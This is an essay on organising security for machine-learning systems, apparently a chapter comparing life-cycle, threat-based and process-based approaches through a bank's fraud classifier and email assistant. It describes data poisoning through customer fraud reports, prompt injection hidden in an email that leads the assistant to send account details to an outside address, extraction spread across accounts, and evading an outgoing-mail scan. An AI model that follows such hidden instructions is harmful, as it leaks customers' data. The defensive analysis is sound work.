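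Query limits slow extraction. An attacker who needs 100,000 answers to copy a model would take 200 days at 500 queries a day, but only four days with 50 accounts. The bank would therefore have to look for similar queries across accounts as well as limit each account.

Logs are useful only if somebody knows what to look for. NSA's rule of thumb is that a gradual fall in a model's accuracy is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic fall is more likely to be an attack. That would help with a crude attack, but the bank's attacker would barely change the overall figures. An innocent event, such as the launch of a new payment service, could also cause an abrupt change. The bank can use the rule to decide when to investigate, but a gradual change doesn't rule out an attack. NCSC also advises treating logs as sensitive, since they may contain what customers typed.

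Ordinary deletion often leaves data recoverable on a drive. NSA lists three remedies: overwriting the data, erasing the drive's storage blocks, and cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to an encrypted drive, making the remaining data unreadable. The bank first has to find the copies, including the archived classifiers it kept as fallbacks, and the inventory under principle 5 helps it do so.

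### Where the bank's two attacks fall in the table

The 200 false reports affect at least five stages. They enter at data collection and carry their false labels into preparation. Evaluation misses them if the bank takes its test data from the same week's records. Retraining gives the attacker a new chance every week, and the damage appears in operation, when stolen cards pass the classifier. The bank has the best information for checking a report at collection, before the report becomes an ordinary row in a table.

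The malicious email arrives in the operation row. Logging would record what the assistant did with it, and an analyst might notice afterwards that account details had gone to an unknown address. The controls that could limit the damage beforehand are in earlier rows. A threat model would list email as a route for attackers, a security test would show whether the assistant follows instructions in hidden text, and minimal permissions would prevent it from emailing outside addresses.

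The control for an attack sometimes belongs at a different stage from the one where the attack appears. If a bank made each stage's team responsible only for the attacks that appear there, the operations staff would have to deal with prompt injection, although the engineers who connected the assistant had already decided how much harm such an attack could do.

### Objections to the stage list

Stages overlap, and the organisations that write the lists divide them differently. The 2023 guidelines put securing the infrastructure under deployment, while EN 304 223 puts it under development. DSIT acknowledges that international frameworks have "no consistent view" of what forms the AI life cycle. ETSI matches its stages to only four of the eight in ISO/IEC 22989, leaving inception, verification and validation, continuous validation, and re-evaluation without a counterpart. A bank that organised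 its work by ISO/IEC 22989 would find no ETSI security provisions assigned to continuous validation, although its testers would be well placed to notice an attack.

Many controls also serve several stages. The bank needs access control when it collects data, trains a model and runs it, and a hash is useless unless somebody computes it at one stage and checks it at another. NSA's own table lists risks from the data supply chain in all six stages and maliciously modified data in five. If nearly every stage has the same risk, dividing the life cycle into stages does little to help the bank decide where to spend its money.

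The objection that troubles me-too auditing most is box-ticking.

In an audit of that kind, an organisation copies others' paperwork, and the auditor checks only that it exists. The bank could hold a threat model that never mentions customer reports, a training course nobody remembers and a log nobody reads, and still meet the corresponding requirements. Cost makes this more likely. Of the 65 organisations that answered DSIT's question about cost, 62% expected financial or other effects from the code, though very few gave figures. DSIT replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. That may be true for the bank as a whole, but the team filling in the forms has its own budget and deadline.

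More detailed requirements would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. When DSIT asked whether the draft had enough detail, 45% of 107 respondents said yes and 32% said no. DSIT didn't add detail to the code because it didn't want to be prescriptive, and commissioned a separate guide with examples instead.

The main reply to the first two objections also comes from Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which explains that some principles apply outside the stage under which they appear. Testing, for example, is listed under development but is also very important for deployment. Organisations may use solutions other than those in the guide, and the frequency of "regular" work depends on the risk, from continuous or daily to once a year. NCSC likewise lists infrastructure under deployment but asks organisations to secure it throughout the life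 cycle. The stages are headings for finding the controls, and a team doesn't have to finish one stage before starting the next.

This resolves the complaint about overlap but weakens the original view. If testing, access control and data checks run through the whole life cycle, it is not quite true that each stage needs its own controls. The list still helps a team notice what it has forgotten. The cash-machine team, which has never thought about attackers, would benefit more from the list than the fraud team would.

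The reply doesn't address box-ticking. Sotiropoulos doesn't explain how to verify that an organisation meets each provision. ETSI has assigned that to a separate specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development when techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it in January 2026. In the meantime, an auditor at the bank could check more than whether a log exists, for instance by asking which alerts somebody followed up last month and what they found.

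## The view that controls should follow assets and threats

By the end of a week, the bank's 100,000 payment records are stored in several places. The app's database holds the customer reports, the analysts have a prepared table, the testers have part of it, the archive keeps a copy with each retired classifier, and a data scientist may have another on a laptop. Someone who wants to alter or steal the records will pick the copy that is easiest to reach, whatever stage of the life cycle it belongs to. Some specialists would therefore organise security around assets (the things an attacker wants to change, steal or disable) and threats (the ways of doing so).

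### The case for starting from the attacker's target

Assets last beyond the stage that produced them. Training produces the fraud classifier's parameter file, which is then stored in a registry, loaded on the payment servers and archived for as long as the bank keeps old versions. A thief can copy it from any of these places. If controls are listed by stage, the rule about who may read the file has to appear under training, deployment and decommissioning, and a different team may be responsible for each entry. The registry falls between training and deployment, so each of those teams may assume that the other protects it. A list ordered by asset has one entry for the file, which names everyone who can read or change it.

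The assistant's standing instructions fit a list of life-cycle stages even less well. An employee can change them in a minute when no project is in progress, and the new wording affects every later answer.

Some attacks also cross stages. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes an intruder who steals a model from the development environment, uses the copy to find inputs that fool it, and then sends those inputs to the live system. A bank that filed its incidents by stage might record the theft and the later missed frauds separately and never connect them. The data-security guide that NSA issued with partners such as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) partly reflects this view, because it deals with protecting one asset, data, across all six of its life-cycle stages.

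Starting from threats can also save work, because a team can drop the ones that don't matter to it. OWASP, for example, says a team can ignore attacks that reconstruct a model's training data if that data isn't sensitive. The bank's cash-machine team could drop privacy attacks because it trains its forecast on withdrawal totals, and prompt injection because it has no language model. That leaves two threats, which are easier to take seriously than ETSI's 49 mandatory provisions. Someone could tamper with the totals, or perhaps read the forecast to learn which machines hold the most cash.

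### How OWASP sorts threats

The *AI Security Overview* is the front page of the OWASP AI Exchange, a free catalogue of more than 300 pages with over 170 authors. Rob van der Veer, the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, founded the Exchange in 2022. OWASP distinguishes threats during development, threats carried out through input to a model, and other threats to the running system. Its main matrix sorts these threats by asset and kind of harm. The table condenses that matrix and adds examples from the bank.

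| Asset and harm | Where the attacker acts | Threats | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, manipulated | Use of the running model | Evasion; prompt injection | The email with hidden instructions |
| | Break-in to the deployed model | Alteration of the model in place | A swapped classifier on the payment server |
| | Development environment | Data poisoning; direct alteration of the model | A changed label in the training table |
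| | Supply chain | A model poisoned before delivery | The downloaded foundation model |
| Training data, disclosed | Use of the running model | Sensitive output; reconstruction; tests of who was in the data | The assistant repeats an old conversation |
| | Development environment | Data leak | A stolen laptop |
| Model, copied | Use of the running model; break-in; development environment | Extraction; direct theft | A copy of the fraud classifier |
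| Model, made unavailable | Use of the model | Resource exhaustion | Thousands of long questions to the assistant |
| Model input, disclosed | Any running computer system | Input leak | Customer emails in an outside supplier's logs |

OWASP calls the second column "Attack surface with lifecycle", but the column covers only two periods, development and run time. Planning, evaluation and retirement have no rows of their own, so it is not obvious where the archive of retired classifiers belongs.

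The bank's planted records don't fit the matrix well either. OWASP lists training data poisoning under the development environment, which suggests an intruder in the bank's engineering systems, but the attacker sent the false reports through the live app without entering those systems. Because the bank retrains weekly, development and run time overlap, and what a customer types on Monday is training data by Friday. A team that read the matrix literally would guard the training database and leave the app's report button unprotected.

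### MITRE's timeline of the attacker

*ATLAS* (2020), a knowledge base of attacks on AI from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is instead organised mainly by tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as gathering information, getting into a system, stealing data or avoiding detection. Each tactic has a list of techniques for achieving it. The security firm Expel, in *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, counted 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in August 2026.

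The tactics give a rough timeline of an attack. During Reconnaissance, the bank's attacker would learn how the bank uses customer reports, perhaps from a technical blog by its data scientists. Taking over the accounts is Resource Development. Poisoning the model is AI Attack Staging. MITRE also mentions poisoned training data under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, because the false pattern stays in the model even after a password is changed. The stolen-card payments fall under Impact, where MITRE observes that a business process can look fine after an attacker has altered it.

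An analyst who found the false reports could use this order to ask what the attacker must have done earlier and what would come next. But the order follows the attacker's steps, so it doesn't tell the bank which of its own activities to check.

MITRE's defences supply some of that. PromptRiskDB republishes one of them, *Sanitize Training Data*, and ties it to three life-cycle stages that match stages of CRISP-ML(Q): business and data understanding, data preparation, and monitoring and maintenance. MITRE advises cleaning training data before training, and repeatedly for a model that goes on learning, which for the bank means every week.

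Each technique also has a maturity label, from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized", the last meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents. The bank can use the labels to decide which threats to deal with first, but a technique used only in frauds that nobody noticed would not be labeled "realized".

*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) applies ATLAS systematically to the automated pipelines that build and release models. According to the paper, a single misconfiguration can lead to stolen credentials, large financial losses and poisoned training data. Sorting strictly by threat would therefore put one badly configured pipeline under several headings, and the engineer who can fix it might not look under any of them.

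### The draft European standard, prEN 18282

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have organised *prEN 18282*, their draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, by threat. It is meant to support the cybersecurity article of the European Union's AI Act. They released the draft for comment in May 2026, with a German deadline of 15 July, according to DIN (2026). Publication is planned for January 2027, and the text may change before then.

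DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026) explains that the draft is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. The AI Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection, so at the bank the draft is aimed at a model that scores loan applicants, not the fraud classifier. Following it would be voluntary for both, but if the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a loan model that conforms to it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC also allow its use for systems that aren't high-risk, such as the classifier.

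Under the draft, the provider describes the circumstances in which the system runs and lists its assets, using an annex of AI-specific assets that is part of the draft's requirements. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents each step. For the fraud classifier, the asset is the set of customer reports, the vulnerability is that anyone who controls an account can write a label, and the threat is data poisoning.

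CEN-CENELEC name five kinds of threat.

Data poisoning here includes tampering with what a model reads while in use, as well as with its training data. An outsider who altered the bank's refund page to mislead the assistant would therefore be poisoning data. Model poisoning is tampering with the model itself, such as its parameters or a pre-trained component. Evasion has the same meaning as before. Confidentiality attacks cover extraction, privacy attacks and the theft of standing instructions.

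The fifth, model flaws, fits the list poorly. CEN-CENELEC define a flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that exists whether or not anyone attacks. That makes flaws vulnerabilities, which the draft elsewhere asks the provider to identify separately, so a team working through the list could easily enter the same weakness twice.

For each of the five, the draft has one subclause each on prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control measures. CEN-CENELEC use "control" only for measures that limit or contain an attack's consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. In ordinary security usage, the word covers any protective measure.

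The draft covers prompt injection much more briefly. It defines the attack, whether a user types the instructions or they are hidden in a document, but it covers threats to generative AI together in one short clause, without the five-part division. The bank would therefore find 25 subclauses that might help with its classifier and about a page specifically on systems like its assistant.

The draft accounts for time through testing. It has separate tests for resistance to poisoning, for evasion, for confidentiality and for exploitable flaws, and a combined exercise for red-teamers. A clause on life cycle triggers ties testing to events in a system's life, so that a test result doesn't remain valid indefinitely. OWASP, which contributed 70 pages to the draft, explains that a change to a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can make earlier evidence worthless. If the bank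 gave its assistant permission to issue refunds, last month's test of hidden instructions in an email would no longer show how much damage such an email could do.

Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Many providers will probably need this exception because defences against poisoning are immature, so the standard's strictness will depend on how strictly reviewers assess the justifications.

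### ISO/IEC 27090 and its annex

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, its guidance on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. It comes from the subcommittee for information security, not the one that wrote ISO/IEC 5338. It sets no requirements, so a bank can't fail it in an audit, whereas it could fail a provision of ETSI's EN 304 223.

The standard's main text is organized by type of compromise. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide to the standard on a website run by the firm IsecT, counts at least a dozen types, including data and model poisoning, evasion, model theft, prompt injection and attacks that reveal training data. The standard devotes about a page to each, describing the attack, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. Another clause covers how mitigations interact with threats and with one another, which a team can easily overlook if it handles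 one stage at a time. For instance, if the bank strips names and addresses from its records to protect customers, it may also remove the details that would expose a group of linked accounts.

According to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, Clause 5 opens with the statement that attacks "can occur throughout the AI system life cycle". The main text is not organised by stage, so Annex A maps attacks to the AI system life cycle and to assets. A data scientist can look up attacks by current activity, and whoever looks after the model files can look them up by asset. The standard draws on ISO/IEC 22989 and 5338 for the life cycle, so a bank that already uses those two should recognise the stages.

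OWASP's matrix is a free alternative that gives timing in less detail, but it isn't an independent check on the standard. OWASP also contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, and van der Veer worked on both standards. Where the three catalogues list the same threats, it is partly because some of the same people wrote them.

ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate, capable attackers and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The criticism is fair, and it shows a difference between listing assets and listing threats, which this view usually combines. A list of outside attacks may omit both a bank employee who relabels 200 payments as a favour to a friend and a faulty script that does the same by accident. An analyst who starts from a list of assets asks who and what can change the labels, and so covers the employee, the script and the outside fraudster.

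### The planted records under the five measures

The 200 false reports show what the five kinds of measure require in practice.

To prevent the attack, the bank could accept at most three answers of "genuine" per account each week. If the attacker controls ten accounts, 30 false reports get through instead of 200, and the attacker's share of the payments that fit the pattern falls from a half to about 13%. The limit works only if the bank also leaves the other 170 payments out of the training data. Payments that nobody reports as fraud enter the training data as "genuine", so if the bank ignored the surplus reports but kept the payments, they would still have the labels the attacker wanted.

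Detection depends on looking at small groups of payments. The number of payments that fit the pattern has doubled from 200 to 400. If an analyst sorted groups of similar payments by how fast they had grown and had the cardholders behind 40 payments in this group called, about 20 of the calls would concern the attacker's payments. Reaching as many by calling at random would take 10,000 calls. The analyst has to define the groups sensibly first, and an attacker who spread the payments over twenty weeks would cause a much smaller jump.

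Once cardholders start denying payments, the bank has to respond quickly. It can freeze the accounts, set aside every report they ever sent, postpone the weekly training and keep the old classifier running. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* lists useful questions to ask long before this point, including whether the team could trace a bad record to the moment it entered the dataset, and whether it could isolate the bad content, go back to an earlier model and retrain. If the bank kept only a table of payments and labels, it could not trace the bad records and would have to treat all 100,000 records as suspect.

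If the first false report came eight weeks ago, the bank's last eight classifiers are suspect, and resolving the attack starts with restoring the one before them. That classifier was not trained on the last two months of fraud, so it is only a stopgap until the engineers remove the false records from both the training and test data and retrain. Somebody also has to review the payments that the eight suspect classifiers let through.

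Control, in the draft's narrow sense, would be a rule outside the model. The bank could ask cardholders to confirm every payment above 300 euros to a new merchant, whatever the classifier's score. This would block the larger payments the attacker planned to make using the pattern, even if nobody had noticed the false reports. ISO27001security similarly notes that the emphasis on detection in ISO/IEC 27090 could give the impression that an undetected attack can't be stopped. General-purpose safeguards like this rule don't depend on detection. The rule does annoy honest customers, so a bank would be reluctant to set the threshold much lower.

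### Who acts, and when?

The heading "data poisoning" covers all of this work, but no single person at the bank could do it.

| Measure | Team able to do it | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Developers of the customer app | When each report arrives |
| Detect | Data scientists, with the call centre | Before each weekly training run |
| Respond | Fraud operations | Within hours of the first denials |
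| Resolve | Engineers who run the model registry | Over the following days |
| Control | Payments team | At every payment |

The main objection to sorting by threat is that a threat list shows the bank what could happen, but not who is responsible or when to do the work. The app developers are best placed to stop the false reports, but they don't train models, so they would have little reason to open a standard on AI threats. EN 304 223 at least assigns each principle to the developer, operator or data custodian.

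Supporters can reply that the recent documents supply both. The draft European standard has its triggers and is addressed to the provider, and ISO/IEC 27090 has its annex. OWASP's risk analysis includes a step called "Arrange responsibility", in which the team decides who deals with each threat. OWASP recommends a responsibility matrix where an outside company hosts part of the system. It also suggests drawing the flow of data, instructions and actions through the system, listing the artefacts at each step, and giving every artefact an owner or a supplier.

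The suggestion to assign an owner to each artefact is the most convincing part of the reply. The owner of the customer reports would be responsible for them in the app, the training table and the archive, and would have a reason to talk to the app developers. Assigning an owner to each threat works less well, because the owner of "data poisoning" would have to direct five teams.

The triggers do less than supporters claim because they determine only when to test again, and the bank also has to check reports as they arrive and payments as customers make them. Weekly retraining also makes a trigger difficult to set. If every new classifier counts as a change, the bank must run about fifty rounds of security testing a year. If only major changes count, a classifier poisoned in an ordinary week never triggers a test. The standard also refers only to "the provider", which here is a bank of several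 thousand people, and cannot specify which of them is responsible.

The annex answers the objection about timing by reintroducing the stages. A map of every attack to a stage and an asset holds much the same information as a stage list that names its threats, with the rows and columns swapped. I think the choice between the two lists still matters, because they go wrong in different ways. People fill in a stage list without thinking. A threat list is efficient because the team crosses out the threats that don't apply, but they may cross out one that does.

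The fraud team could make that mistake in good faith. Lunghi and colleagues, who know payment systems well, consider fraud detectors very hard to poison. A team that accepted this would cross data poisoning off its threat list and drop the measures in the table above. It would have no reason to consider poisoning again as it worked through the rest of the list, whereas a team working by stage would have to consider it at collection, at labelling and at every retraining.

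## The view that security belongs in an organisation's existing processes

Some specialists would put AI security into an organisation's existing processes and add only what those processes lack. A bank, for example, has rules for changing its software, vetting its suppliers and responding to security breaches long before it trains a model. Its staff already know the forms, and somebody answers the incident line overnight. These specialists regard a separate AI security programme, with its own lists and meetings, as wasteful and sometimes dangerous.

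### The case against a separate programme

Most of an AI system is ordinary software. A thief who wants a bank's customer records will get more from its payment database than from a privacy attack on its classifier, and the bank already protects the database. ISO/IEC 5338 therefore extends existing software processes, which its introduction calls "an efficient approach" that should bring "efficiency gains, better adoption of AI and mutual understanding".

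A separate programme would duplicate work. The AI team and the security team would each keep a list of suppliers, and one vendor might fill in two questionnaires with different answers. It would also leave gaps, because each team might assume the other patches the server that runs the classifier. The report button, through which the 200 false reports arrived, looks like an ordinary app feature to the AI team and harmless feedback to the security team.

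The existing processes also continue when a project ends. Change control applies in the same way to every new classifier, and incident response covers a leaked file from a retired model as well as a live server. The organisation therefore does not have to decide which stage of the life cycle security belongs to.

Van der Veer would likewise bring data scientists under the procedures that software engineers already follow for testing, documentation and security.

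### NIST's framework for secure software

NIST has worked out this approach in the most detail. Its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a set of practices that an organisation adds to whatever software development process it already uses. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* that few software life-cycle models address security in detail, so the absence of attackers from CRISP-DM is not peculiar to machine learning.

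Each practice consists of tasks, with examples of how to carry them out and references to other standards. For instance, the practice of defining security requirements includes the task of communicating them to suppliers of software components, which an organisation might do by writing a core set into contracts. The organisation picks what suits its risks and budget. Where several companies share the work, an agreement should specify who does each task and how they will show that they did it.

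NIST published version 1.1 in February 2022. In December 2025 it released a draft of version 1.2, which adds one practice on improving over time and one on reliable updates, and it took comments until the end of January 2026. NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed 1.1 as the final version in May 2026.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is the AI supplement, SP 800-218A. It keeps the four groups of practices in version 1.1 of the framework and adds to each. NIST wrote it because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still uses the supplement in its newer work.

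| Group | Purpose in any software project | Main additions for AI | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organisation | Get people, processes and tools ready | Training on threats to models; monitoring of the development environment (new task) | An alert when someone changes a classifier in the registry |
| Protect the Software | Prevent tampering and unauthorised access | Protection of training and test data, and of model parameters and settings (two new tasks) | Only the training pipeline can write to the table of payments |
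| Produce Well-Secured Software | Release software with few weaknesses | Checks on data before use (new practice with three tasks); tests of acquired models | Calls to a sample of cardholders before the weekly run |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities | Find and fix the weaknesses that remain | Analysis of inputs and outputs; criteria for stopping a model or restoring an older one | A written rule for switching off the assistant |

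The supplement has 48 tasks, of which 42 come from version 1.1 and six are new. Booth and colleagues add nothing to ten of the old tasks, such as securing developers' computers, but attach AI-specific advice to the other 32. The count gives some support to both sides, because the old framework needed few new tasks but about three-quarters of its existing ones needed further explanation to make sense for AI.

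The new practice on data is the most useful one for the fraud classifier. Its first task is to analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use. Booth and colleagues suggest methods including anomaly detection, noise reduction and fact-checking. Only fact-checking deals directly with false labels on real payments, and at the bank it would mean calling cardholders. The second task is to track where data came from and record which data has no known origin. The third is to include adversarial samples (inputs built to mislead a model) in the training and test data.

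They also recommend retesting models after every retraining, so the bank's tests would have to be largely automatic.

Their priorities are harder to understand. They give high priority to planning a response to weaknesses, and recommend having criteria for going back to an earlier version. But they give low priority to archiving each release, even though the bank can only go back to an earlier classifier if it has kept a copy.

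The supplement covers neither of the bank's systems completely. NIST wrote it for generative AI and very large foundation models, so the classifier is strictly outside its scope, although the supplement's data checks suit the classifier well. The bank would find advice on writing code that checks the assistant's inputs, but the supplement excludes deployment and operation, so the bank would have to rely on its own operating procedures once the malicious email arrived.

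### How ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 divide the work

Companies outside the United States more often organise security around ISO/IEC 27001. This standard sets out a management system for information security, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews that an organisation's leaders use to manage it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out a management system for developing, supplying and using AI responsibly, which includes addressing effects on people such as unfair loan decisions.

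The two standards have the same main clauses, from leadership and planning to internal audit and improvement, so the bank could hold one management review and use the same auditors for both. For each standard, it assesses its risks, chooses controls from an annex, and records why it left any out. An accredited body can then certify the result.

The annex to the 2022 edition of 27001 has 93 controls. They cover much of what the bank needs for its servers and suppliers, including change management, supplier relationships, secure development, logging and incident management. The annex to 42001 has 38 controls, nine of which concern the AI life cycle. The organisation must set objectives for responsible development, define the processes for achieving them, specify what the system has to do, document the design, and decide how to verify and validate it. The other life-cycle controls cover a deployment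 plan, monitoring during operation, technical documentation for users and others, and event logs.

Another five controls in ISO/IEC 42001 deal with data, including its quality and provenance. The organisation decides which life cycle stages to use and what counts as passing each one. For more detail, it can turn to ISO/IEC 5338, which ISO and IEC describe as expanding on the life cycle processes in 42001.

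None of the 38 controls in 42001 has security in its title, though the guidance on monitoring mentions threats such as data poisoning. The division is sensible, but the controls in both standards can miss an attack. The 200 false reports came from customers' accounts with valid passwords, so they look like authorised use to the staff who run the 27001 controls, and like complete, well-formatted data from a known source to the staff who run the 42001 controls. The bank could therefore hold both certificates and still train on the false reports.

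### NIST's drafts for AI systems

SP 800-53 is NIST's main catalogue of security controls. American government agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. For AI, NIST is writing "overlays", each of which selects controls from the catalogue for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. It plans one each for generative AI, AI agents, developers, and predictive models such as the fraud classifier.

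In an annotated outline for the first of these, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has a risk process, a security programme and the catalogue's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. NIST works through 11 sample controls, five of them from that set, and keeps the wording of each but adds an explanation for AI. For vulnerability scanning, it also proposes when to scan, including after any significant change to the model or its pipeline.

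NIST adds such an explanation to impact analysis, the control under which staff work out what a change might affect before they make it. It notes that a minor configuration change can significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. If the bank's engineers updated a library and the new version rounded payment amounts differently, they would normally test whether the program still ran. Following NIST's explanation, they would also check whether the classifier still caught the same frauds.

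This is good evidence for the view, because NIST started from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI and matched those attacks to existing controls. However, NIST chose the 11 as illustrations, and it asked reviewers whether the catalogue needs new controls. One of its two test cases resembles the bank's problem. A company uses a model to rank job applicants and updates it after successful and unsuccessful hires, so outsiders supply some of the data the model learns from.

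NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts an organisation's security goals into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies these functions to securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI, and is not meant to replace existing frameworks. The preliminary draft has about 20 pages of tables on governing and about six on recovering, the function a bank with eight suspect classifiers would need.

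Neither project is finished. NIST planned to publish the first overlay for comment by June 2026 and complete the series in 2027, but on 20 October the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. (The name changed that day because an executive order had told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The Cyber AI Profile has become the Cyber SI Profile for the same reason. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May, but in November 2026 the *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

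*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants in January raised the stability of the profile over time and the need for consistent terms. Stability is already a concern for the overlays. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a new draft of its attack taxonomy, with a focus on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The overlay outline uses the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, so NIST may have to redo some of the matching before it publishes anything final.

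### The false reports in the bank's existing processes

Change control is how the bank approves changes to running systems. An engineer files a request that describes the change, the tests and how to undo it, and somebody approves it. Many organisations approve routine changes once, in advance. A weekly classifier update seems to suit advance approval because the same scripts run every time. The request would correctly record that the code is the same as last week's, but it would not cover the data, which contains the 200 false reports.

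The bank's first addition would be to treat the data as part of the change. Each request would list the dataset's hash, the number of customer reports in it, and any group of similar payments that had grown by more than half in a week. The attacker's group, which doubled, would be listed. But if the bank sorted its payments into 300 groups and 1% of them grew that fast for innocent reasons, about three more would be listed every week. To avoid stopping every release, the bank could train without the listed groups while it called some of the cardholders. The classifier would then learn about new shopping habits a week or two late.

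Supplier review would miss the false reports because it covers companies that sell data to the bank, and these reports came from customers. A second addition would be to review customer feedback the same way, asking who can send it, how the bank knows who they are, and what happens if it is wrong.

The third addition takes the least extra work because it uses a process the bank already has. The bank deals with stolen accounts every day. Staff lock the account, refund the owner, reset the password and close the case. The closing form could include a question about whether the account sent any payment reports while the attacker controlled it. If it did, staff would remove those reports from the training data and tell the data scientists which classifiers had learned from them. This works only after somebody has noticed the takeover.

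### The malicious email in the bank's existing processes

The bank's supplier questionnaire probably covers finances, backups and how soon the supplier reports a breach. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the integrity, provenance and security of an acquired model, then scanning and testing it before use. For the assistant, the bank would add questions about which hidden-instruction attacks the provider had tested the model against and whether the model was connected to tools during those tests. Because the bank downloaded the model, there may be nobody to answer, and the bank would have to run the tests itself.

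Ordinary access rules could do more. Every program at the bank has an account with permissions, and somebody reviews those permissions regularly. NIST suggests giving training pipelines and similar services their own accounts with minimal rights, and the same rule suits the assistant. A reviewer would ask why the assistant can write to any address when it only needs to answer customers at the addresses the bank has on file. Limiting it to those addresses would stop the attack in the example, and the reviewer wouldn't need to know about language models to do this.

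The bank's mail system may also scan outgoing messages for account numbers, a common safeguard against careless employees. This scan could catch the assistant's message too. An attacker who expected the scan would tell the assistant to write the digits as words.

The bank could clean up with its phishing procedure, in which the security team finds and deletes every copy of the message and blocks the sender. To deal with the assistant, the team would also need logs of what the assistant had read and done, and the authority to switch it off. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and to continue by other means. At the bank, support staff would then answer the emails themselves, so the bank would have to keep enough staff to do this.

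### What would still be missing

Even with these additions, nothing reliably starts the incident process. The phishing procedure usually begins when an employee reports an odd message, but no human could see the instructions in this one. A classifier that approves a few hundred bad payments doesn't crash a server or set off an intrusion alarm. If the bank grades incidents by hours of downtime or number of leaked records, a slowly failing model might not qualify as an incident.

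The process for handling software weaknesses is designed for weaknesses that can be fixed. The team opens a ticket, waits for the vendor's patch, installs it and closes the ticket. Prompt injection has no patch, so the ticket would stay open for years, or somebody would mark the risk as accepted and people would stop thinking about it. The bank would need a way to keep reviewing a weakness that it can limit but not remove.

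Existing processes also don't make anyone responsible for whether a label is true. The approvers can require telephone calls to cardholders, but they don't run the call centre. Somebody has to pay for the calls every week, including the many weeks when the calls reveal no problems.

### Security staff and data scientists

Critics doubt that the people in these processes could secure machine-learning systems. Security teams know about passwords and servers but may not recognise a poisoned dataset. Data scientists know the data, but they often work on their own copies in experimental programs, so change control covers only the finished model.

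Nair (2026) argues in the opinion article *The Shared Language Needed to Secure and Govern AI Systems* that security professionals need to understand enough about data and statistics to explain how models learn and predict. A small calculation shows why. Suppose each week's verification data contains 500 frauds and the classifier's true recall is 85%. Chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Measured recall would then fall by two points or more from the previous week nearly one week in five, even without an attack or drift. A security analyst who didn't know this would needlessly open an incident several times a year, and would probably start ignoring the figure.

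Supporters answer that the lack of knowledge is a reason to bring the two groups together, because a separate AI programme would let each remain ignorant of the other's work. ISO/IEC count data scientists among AI developers and advise organisations new to AI to check whether their staff have the right skills. Booth and colleagues give high priority to training everyone involved in secure development, including on threats to AI models. Security staff can also start from controls they already know. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, matches 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 existing frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO.

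That answers the first half of the objection better than the second. A security officer can look up prompt injection in the crosswalk and find a familiar control, then learn the rest with help. But training doesn't make a data scientist submit an experiment for review. ISO/IEC's advice on skills is also only a recommendation, because ISO/IEC adds no tasks to the process for managing staff. The bank could get further by deploying only models that its own pipeline had built from registered data, so that data scientists would have to use the pipeline to get their work into production.

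The bank has change control, supplier review and a security team on call, and NIST assumes in its overlays that organisations have these. A smaller organisation, such as a twelve-person firm that fine-tunes assistants for banks, may have none of them. It would have to set these up first, and a customer such as the bank may be the only one able to insist on it.

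## The view that checks belong at decisions on privacy, approval and audit

Supporters of a fourth view put checks at the few points where a person decides whether a project may continue, and they want that person to be independent of the builders. Their reason is that a warning can't stop a project unless someone with the power to refuse reads it. For example, the bank's change request for next week's classifier could mention that one group of payments had doubled, and the bank could still release the classifier.

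### The case for checking at decisions

Suppose the data scientists notice on Thursday that 200 labels look odd, and the new classifier is due on Friday. They have worked on it all week, and a late release would let new kinds of fraud through. They could honestly conclude that the labels can wait. A reviewer from another department, whose targets don't include the release date, has less reason to reach that conclusion.

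The bank also has only five decisions to make: whether to start a project, whether it may use the data, whether to release the system, whether to keep running it, and how to retire it. It can have a senior independent person make each of them, but it can't assign one to each of the 49 mandatory provisions in EN 304 223. Each decision then leaves a record of who made it, when, and what evidence they had, and an auditor can ask how often that person has refused.

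Besides a recall figure, the reviewer needs information from the threat models, data checks and tests that the other views recommend.

### Whether to start

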